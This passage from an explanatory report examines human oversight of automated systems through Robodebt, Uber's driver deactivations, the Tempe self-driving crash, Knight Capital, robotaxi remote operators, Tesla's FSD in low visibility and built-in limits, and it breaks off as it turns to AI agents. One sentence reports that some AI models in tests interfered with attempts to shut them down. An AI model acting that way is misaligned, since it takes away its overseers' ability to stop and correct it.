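Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department had the legal power to demand these documents itself, and by leaving the work to recipients it in effect reversed the burden of proof. Some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, and a debt could stand simply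 because the recipient had not answered the letter.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, notes that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

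Some people contested their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard welfare appeals, ruled against income averaging many times. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, counted the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

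Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would connect challenges to decisions with audits. The Commission recommended that officials tell senior staff about tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on social security. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

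### Who bears the cost of waiting?

Reversing a decision cannot always undo what happened in the meantime. If a review took 65 days, the Appeals Centre's average, a tenant who pays rent monthly would miss at least two payments before getting an answer. A driver without an account cannot earn and may have no way to recover the lost fares.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The ruling covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud as well as blocks for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated on the case. The Dutch authority treated even a temporary block as a significant decision because it stops a driver's income. The drivers complained in 2020, so the decision took six years.

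Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In a Reuters report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. If so, a human did review some of the blocks afterwards, but drivers were suspended while they waited for that review.

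A rule could suspend a contested decision until someone has reviewed it, instead of leaving the person suspended in the meantime. The Robodebt commission recommended such a rule for welfare debts, under which the agency should not start or continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly authorises it. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no such rule, so a contested decision can stay in effect during the review.

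Suspending a decision until it is reviewed moves the design towards pre-validation. If the person affected objects in time, the decision takes effect only once a human reviewer approves it; otherwise, it takes effect automatically. The person affected, rather than the organisation, in effect chooses which cases need approval.

Suspending a decision until it is reviewed works well for debts, because the agency can collect later. Other decisions are harder to suspend. Suspending the refusal of a loan would mean lending the money, and suspending the refusal of a benefit would mean making payments that the agency might never recover. If Uber had to lift every contested block, a driver who really was defrauding passengers could continue until the review. On social media, a person could get a post taken down, at least for a while, by contesting the platform's refusal to remove it.

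Suspending a decision during review also gives people a reason to object even when they expect to lose, because objecting delays the decision's effect. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 adverse decisions a week and can review 100 objections a week. It can keep up if 5% of people object. If suspension raises that to 15%, the backlog grows by 50 cases a week, and people with good objections wait behind those who objected only for the delay.

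A narrower rule would suspend a decision only if it would cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, as an eviction would. Another option is to set the organisation a deadline, after which the decision lapses if nobody has reviewed it. The Appeals Centre similarly issues default decisions when content isn't supplied by a deadline, but a binding version would give the organisation a much stronger reason to act.

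### Cheap for whom?

One argument for review after the decision is speed, since most people whose decision is correct get it at once and never need a reviewer. Another is that it takes less staff time. Even at one minute each, the 165 million appeals under the DSA would take 2.75 million hours, or about 1,500 people working for a year, and approving every moderation decision beforehand would take far longer.

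Objections also direct reviewers to the cases where review is most useful. Errors are rare overall but common among contested decisions, so reviewers are less likely to overturn too many correct outputs. An objection may contain the fact that the system lacked, whereas a caseworker approving the same file beforehand would have to suspect that something was missing.

But this efficiency depends on unpaid work by the people affected, who have to find the error, collect the evidence and endure the delay. People with little money, time or confidence are the least likely to manage this. The organisation may also gain from errors that nobody contests. An agency that sends out 1,000 wrong debt notices and cancels the 100 that people dispute can still collect on the other 900, so it has little financial reason to make objecting easier.

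The objection is strongest where the organisation could easily have checked the facts itself, as in Robodebt, and weaker where only the person knows them. Part of the remedy is to make the organisation obtain the records it has the power to demand and prove a debt before collecting it. Random audits would cover people who never object. When someone successfully contests a decision, the organisation should also search for other cases with the same fault. If the Australian department had treated the early tribunal rulings as findings about income averaging itself, it could have reopened every debt based on that method, including those of people who had already paid without objecting.

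## Can a person watching a running system stop it in time?

A person can often stop a system in time if its faults take minutes or longer to cause harm and someone has decided beforehand when to stop it. On the road, the person may have only two to four seconds, about as long as drivers need to take control.

### The time budget

Live monitoring with deactivation prevents harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to stop < reaction window

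The system's stopping time counts because a machine can still do damage after someone has pressed the button.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and the driver needs three seconds to take over from the software. The car covers 90 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so the car needs 154 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 120 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 22 metres a second. A driver who took over one second sooner would still hit it, but at about 8 metres a second.

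Driving more slowly helps more. At 15 metres a second, a driver who needs the full three seconds can stop within 61 metres. A speed limit set in advance is a design-time constraint, and here it gives the overseer time to intervene.

### Why watching gets harder as systems improve

Norman Mackworth's 1950 studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, indicated that after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on these studies and concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults. But then someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months will probably not be checking. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down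 numbers without taking them in.

People are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, so a safer system tends to have a less attentive overseer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on "automation complacency", or inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants.

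Skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge points out that a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Overseers also lose track of what the system is doing. At manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

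People overseeing an automated system may fail to stop it in time if they don't understand it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies because they had too little training and information about it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither prepares them fully, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

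### How quickly do drivers take over?

*Takeover time* usually runs from a warning or an event on the road to the driver's first intervention. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) counts braking, steering or pressing a button as an intervention. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The 19.79-second mean was an outlier, as all other means in the 2021 dataset of 519 were 8.7 seconds or less. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and 261 metres in 8.7 seconds.

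These figures are group averages, so they don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Those drivers are the most likely to crash, and a safe time budget has to allow for them. Takeover times in real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators. In one set of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, the mean time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer.

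A quick takeover can still be a bad one, for example if the driver grabs the wheel after one second but swerves into the next lane. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover quality also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation.

In many of these experiments, the driver gets an explicit request to take over. Without one, the driver has to notice the danger unaided, and there is no upper limit on how long that takes.

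### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving. The operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking control in an emergency. NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
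|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards a mobile phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 74 metres from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle and predicts that it will stay still | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
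| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Hits the pedestrian at about 63 km/h and brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software reclassified the pedestrian several times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to handle people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

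The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds falls within that range. An attentive operator would therefore likely have prevented the crash, as the NTSB concluded, but the margin was small.

Uber's operator was streaming a video and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged the operator. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about operator complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the inward-facing cameras.

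When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also let its software brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. The camera makes the operator more likely to notice a hazard, but the braking changes help more when time is short because they do not depend on the operator.

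### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a software fault on 1 August 2012. Its order router used ordinary automation, not AI, but the people watching it faced the same problem of stopping a running system in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

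In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. After a later change, Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

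From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending a continuous stream of orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

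Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, did not display the account's $2 million limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

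The operator in Tempe noticed the danger too late, whereas Knight's staff noticed it early in the trading day but spent the time they had to react trying to understand it. They could have cut the router off from the market without knowing the cause. According to the SEC, they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have removed the delay for diagnosis. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no automatic limit that would have stopped the orders.

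### The kill function in EU trading rules

EU Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order.

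Other parts of the regulation help the firm use the kill function in time. The firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Its compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. A firm with Knight's problem would therefore have had an alarm, a way to trace the orders and someone authorised to act.

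Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, though. Knight's router was getting orders executed so fast that cancelling those still waiting would have saved little unless the firm also blocked new ones. Even then, Knight would have been left with the mistaken trades it had already made. Cancelling everything may also remove orders meant to offset a firm's other risks, so traders may hesitate to do it on a vague suspicion.

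### Who watches the robotaxis?

Driverless car companies in the United States have largely stopped having someone watch each car. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, its software sends a request to a remote agent, who answers.

The agents' powers vary. Waymo's agents give advice that the car can reject. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres the car proposes that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour, which amounts to pre-validation. According to Tesla's letter to US Senator Edward Markey, its agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff cannot drive Aurora's trucks at all. If nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, which would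 be far too long for continuous watching but may be reasonable for answering requests.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (February 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but not every vehicle is on the road at once, and Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential. The figures are also dated, because Waymo had expanded from six US cities to 13 metropolitan areas by September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

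The ratio is hard to judge without knowing how often cars need help. The seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey's questions all refused to disclose this, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did say that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

Remote agents are too slow to prevent most collisions. Average one-way transmission delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that disclosed them. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 7.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds that a signal takes to reach Waymo's agents abroad. The agent must then look at the scene and respond, and the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to the senator. Waymo says the requests its cars send to agents are not designed for collision avoidance, which it leaves to the car.

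Remote agents can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo's cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one did not.

### A stopped system can still do harm

Pressing a stop button is safe only if the system has a safe state to stop in. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient unless staff have another way to keep them breathing. Shutting down the software that balances a power grid could cut off hospitals. Bainbridge made the same point about aircraft, which pilots have to stabilise because they cannot shut them down in the air. This is why Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state.

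A safe state for one car may not be safe for a whole fleet, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask an agent for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

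A remote team that copes on an ordinary day can fall behind when many cars need help at once. For example, 70 agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 140 a minute. If 700 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said it showed the need to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

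Restarting a stopped fleet can be difficult too. Some of the stranded robotaxis blocked one another. According to commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, clearing them may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote agents treat each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the road during an earthquake, flood or fire.

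Waymo's specialists can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, although by February 2026 they had done so only in training. Staff should regularly rehearse any stop function they have never used in a real incident, including with many vehicles at once.

The stop function also has to work whatever the system is doing, and in tests some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

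### Constant watching or an alert?

Someone who watches constantly can notice a danger that the software has misjudged, as an attentive operator might have done in Tempe. But attention fades, and one person can watch only a few systems. Alerts let one person cover many more, but an undetected fault, such as a car's failure to recognise an obstacle, triggers no alert. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. EDPS warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty may not hand over control unless its designers have explicitly enabled it to.

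An alert can help a person notice a problem sooner, but they may then spend the time saved working out what has just happened. Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore the alert, and raising the threshold to reduce them makes it late. Adding more alarms is not a solution either, since Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators.

An alarm is more useful if it does not depend on the system it monitors. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, a check the SEC cited as an example of what the firm lacked. This check would have revealed millions of surplus orders even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Similarly, Volvo's emergency braking could have reacted to the pedestrian in Tempe even though Uber's software had misclassified her.

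Constant watching makes most sense where a person can see dangers that no available alarm would catch, shifts are short, and the overseer has time to act. For the housing agency, which can have days to react, an alert is better, as long as it goes to someone with the authority to halt the system and hand the claims to caseworkers.

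## What can be settled by limits built in before the system runs?

A built-in limit can settle any case that somebody foresaw and the system can detect. It can act within milliseconds without anyone's attention, so it suits harm that develops faster than a person can react. It fails when nobody foresaw the situation, or when the system does not detect that it has left the conditions its makers planned for.

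### Four kinds of limit

Some limits restrict the conditions of use, for example by letting a car drive itself only on motorways. Others cap size, speed or number, such as the maximum value of a share order. Others forbid an action outright. Spain's VioGén can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and in California an insurer's AI cannot refuse care as medically unnecessary. Referral rules send unusual cases to a person, who must decide them before anything takes effect, so those cases are handled by approval beforehand.

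These limits differ in how much the system has to detect. The software only has to check its own output to enforce a ban on an action, and compare two numbers to enforce a cap. A limit on operating conditions depends on sensor readings of the outside world, which can be wrong. A rule that refers unusual cases to a person needs a definition of "unusual", and the people writing it are least likely to have thought of the strangest cases.

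### From measurement to fallback

A working limit has four parts: a condition that the system can measure, a sensor or check that measures it, a threshold, and a fallback for when the system crosses the threshold. The European Commission's driverless car, which must stop operating in certain conditions of low visibility, shows how much work this takes. "Low visibility" is too vague for software to apply. An engineer might replace it with *d*, the distance at which the sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. The car is then slow enough if:

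*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*) ≤ *d*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* the time the software needs to react and *a* the rate at which the car can brake. Suppose the software reacts in half a second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the sensors can detect obstacles 100 metres away, the car can safely travel at up to 34 metres a second (123 km/h). At 50 metres, the limit falls to 23 metres a second (83 km/h). If a wet road also reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 18 metres a second (65 km/h). A rule based on visibility alone would therefore allow unsafe speeds in the rain, unless the engineers always assumed a wet road.

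The limit also depends on accurate measurement. If the car estimates that it can detect obstacles at 60 metres when the true distance is 50, the formula allows it to drive at about 26 metres a second. At that speed, the car complies with the limit but will hit a stationary obstacle at about 12 metres a second.

The same four parts appear in other fields, here with invented thresholds for the order and the claim:

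| Part | Car in fog | Share order | Housing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Distance at which the car can detect an obstacle | Value of the order | Gap between declared income and payroll records |
| Check | Cameras, radar or other sensors | Price multiplied by quantity | Comparison of the two figures |
| Threshold | Stopping distance at the current speed | $100 million | 20% |
| Fallback | Slow down, hand over or stop | Reject the order | Send the claim to a caseworker |

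### Operational design domains

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, and covers weather, location, time of day and features of the road and traffic. A car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight, or the streets of a single city at any hour.

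An operational design domain only describes a system's limits, so something has to enforce them. The SAE standard assigns this job according to the level of automation. A driver who must constantly supervise the system is also responsible for noticing when the car is leaving its domain. When the system drives by itself and the person is only on call, the system must detect this and ask the person to take over in good time.

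UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, sets such a domain in law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without continuous input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed cap was originally 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The rules also set minimum following distances, the Commission's other example of a built-in limit. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Manufacturers must also have a strategy, such as slowing the car or preventing the system from being switched on, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range.

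When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a warning that the driver must take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Except after a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre. A car that stayed at 130 km/h for those ten seconds would cover 361 metres, then at least another 163 metres while braking normally.

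Ten seconds is generous compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across experiments, though some drivers may need longer. The more important difference from live monitoring is that the car stops even if the driver has fallen asleep.

The demand also has to come early enough. If the system can anticipate the problem, as with the end of a motorway, it must warn the driver early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. If the system could not anticipate the problem, as with sudden bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects it. In fog, the car may then have to keep driving for ten seconds, although it can slow down. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold for the demand well within what the car can handle, because a car that issues the demand only at its limit will be driving beyond that limit during the handover.

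### Tesla's software in low visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how FSD performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the first phase, in which the agency identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

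In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that software either missed common conditions that impaired visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not established why vehicle detection and the warning software failed together. One plausible explanation is that a system that relies only on cameras has no independent way to check how well the cameras are working.

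Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The improved limit would probably have made no difference in the other six.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could give it grounds to seek a recall, according to the trade publication Transport Topics. NHTSA (2026) put the number of vehicles concerned at about 3.2 million in its opening document.

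In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks about each part of the limit. It asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscurity such as fog after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to disengage. It also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise at all. On the threshold, it requests counts of correct and false detections, and any trade-offs from updates meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. On the fallback, it asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime.

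That last change matters because FSD depends on the driver to take over. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility had become too poor for the software, or that they were responsible for intervening. In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla to justify public statements about FSD. In one, chief executive Elon Musk responded to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has little reason to take over in fog.

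Tesla had until 12 August to answer most of the questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer eight others, including those on individual crashes, alert design and reducing false alarms. The investigation still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. It also doesn't show how often the software detected poor visibility correctly, or whether people driving unaided would have crashed less. Still, the case shows that a warning is a much weaker limit than the one in the Commission's example, where the car stops operating in low visibility. Tesla's software was supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver, who then had to respond.

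### Blocks and warnings in share trading

Limits are easier to enforce in trading because the software can read an order's price and quantity directly. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to block orders automatically if they fall outside set price ranges or exceed a maximum value or volume. Firms must also have a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The regulation also requires a kill function.

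A throttle can limit the damage from a fault like Knight Capital's in 2012, when the firm's router made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes. A limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped the router in about seven seconds, before anyone had to work out what was wrong. A busy broker might need a much higher limit for ordinary business, but even a limit of 100,000 would have stopped it in about a minute.

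Some controls only show a warning, which the trader can dismiss. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell the shares in portions over the day, and it sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

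Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the Citigroup business a total of £61.6 million in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority found that a pop-up had warned the trader, who could dismiss it without scrolling through all the alerts. Citigroup had no block that would have rejected the whole basket. The order was more than 7,000 times the intended size, so even a very loose cap would have caught it.

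A dismissible warning relies on the trader who has just made a mistake to notice it, usually while busy. The trader may also have dismissed dozens of similar warnings that didn't matter. A hard block does not depend on the trader's attention, but it will sometimes stop a large order that the firm wants to place.

The EU regulation deals with this sensibly. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so people other than the trader check each exception beforehand. This takes longer than clicking on a pop-up, but the delay is tolerable if exceptions are rare.

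### Cases the system should not decide

A built-in limit can also require a system to refer some decisions about people to a human. EDPS suggests that a system for assessing welfare claims should identify complex or unclear cases and pass them to a human operator, such as when income records conflict with what the claimant declared or when the claimant cannot document hardship.

Conflicting income figures, as in the housing example, are easy to detect because the software only has to compare two numbers. Undocumented hardship is much harder to detect because the file may contain nothing to compare. A tenant who is about to lose a room in a friend's flat may have no lease or eviction notice, so the software cannot distinguish the claim from any other with a few blank fields. The agency could add a question about hardship to the form, or let claimants ask for a caseworker before the system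 decides.

Another approach is to refer a case to a person when the system's confidence is below a set level, such as 90%. But a wrong answer that the system rates as 99% likely to be correct would not be referred.

A built-in rule that refers every suspected heart attack to emergency care would not help a patient whose heart attack the software had mistaken for something minor. Babylon Health's symptom checker gave health advice to patients of a British GP service. EDPS reports that in 2018 the Care Quality Commission, England's healthcare regulator, raised concerns about cases in which the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

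The threshold also determines how many cases reach the caseworkers. If it is so low that they receive more than they can examine properly, they may give the same hasty approvals that the agency wanted to avoid.

### Unforeseen conditions and needless stops

Designers always leave some conditions out. The EDPS points out that carmakers assume temperatures suitable for human life, since building every car for the Arctic would be too expensive. That is reasonable if the excluded conditions are rare and easy to recognise. Roads are less predictable, because lane markings can be missing, damaged or deliberately altered. A rule that lets a car drive itself only where it can detect lane markings would not help if the markings were clear but led the wrong way.

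How the designers write the rule affects what happens in situations they did not foresee. If the housing agency lists the cases that its system must not decide, the system decides any case missing from the list. If it lists the cases the system is allowed to decide, such as claims in which every record matches, all other cases go to a person. The second approach is safer, but it refers many simple claims because of minor errors such as a misspelt street name. It also can't catch a problem that leaves all the records matching.

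Stricter thresholds have a similar drawback. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips, 100 of them in dangerously poor visibility. With a strict threshold, the software stops 95 of the dangerous trips but also 990 safe ones. With a looser threshold, it stops 70 dangerous trips and only 99 safe ones. The looser threshold avoids 891 needless stops but lets 25 more dangerous trips continue.

A car that brakes for fog that isn't there may cause a collision, and passengers who keep getting stranded will stop using the service. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings, or switch the system off and drive in conditions it could have handled better than they can. The provider then comes under commercial pressure to relax the threshold. The regulator was therefore right to ask Tesla about the side effects of reducing false alarms, because complaints may fall when the software misses more fog.

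As with human reviewers, only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. Until the sensor improves, someone has to decide how many needless stops to accept for each crash prevented. With built-in limits, people make that decision months before the trip, without knowing who will be in the car.

### Is this human oversight?

In its White Paper, the European Commission counted built-in limits as human oversight, but it did not explain why a rule about fog belonged under oversight rather than robustness.

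Baum and Laux distinguish a person who corrects the system in advance from an engineer who merely builds it, because every design choice affects what a system will do later. They set three conditions for advance correction. The person must act during the system's operational life, with a live decision process in view. The limits must be for a specific setting, not for the system's behaviour in general. Most importantly, the person must be able to observe how the system behaves and revise the limits in response. They classify a choice as design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life.

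A following distance that the factory fixes permanently is part of the car's design. A fleet manager who reads near-miss reports each month and raises the visibility threshold on one foggy coastal route is correcting the system, even though the manager never watches a car. The manager judges whether the limits allow the right range of actions, rather than any single action.

Baum and Laux also require an overseer to be prepared and to monitor consciously, so the ability to change a limit is not enough. A manager who is allowed to change the threshold but never opens the reports would not qualify.

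The objection is that built-in limits are ordinary safety engineering rather than human oversight. A fuse limits current and a governor limits a lorry's speed. Manufacturers revise both after accidents, but few people would say that a human oversees each fuse. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It accepts that oversight can also take place before deployment, but regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because the operator can still act before an output takes effect.

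Baum and Laux concede that someone who sets limits in advance shapes the process but cannot step into an individual decision. If the housing agency's rule lets a wrongful refusal through, revising the rule will help later claimants, but the tenant who has already received the refusal letter needs a review.

Nearly every company updates its software after something goes wrong. If that counted as human oversight, a provider could claim to have it even when nobody could interrupt the system. The objection therefore seems right about fixed limits and occasional updates. Baum and Laux have the stronger argument where a particular person regularly receives reports of blocked actions and near misses, and has the authority to tighten the limits or take the system out of service.

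How quickly that person acts also matters. The fatal crash in the Tesla investigation happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla began work on its update seven months later.

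## Do the four designs work for AI agents?

Requiring human approval for every step works badly for AI agents, because people soon approve almost everything. The other three designs scale better, but they too can miss harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as browsing the web, running code it has written or buying things, to reach a goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, defines an agent in practical terms as an AI system with tools that let it act. The housing agency's software produces one output per claim. An agent doing the same job might search the payroll records, email an employer, update the file and write to the tenant, choosing each step based on the result of the last one.

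### Harm that appears only in the sequence

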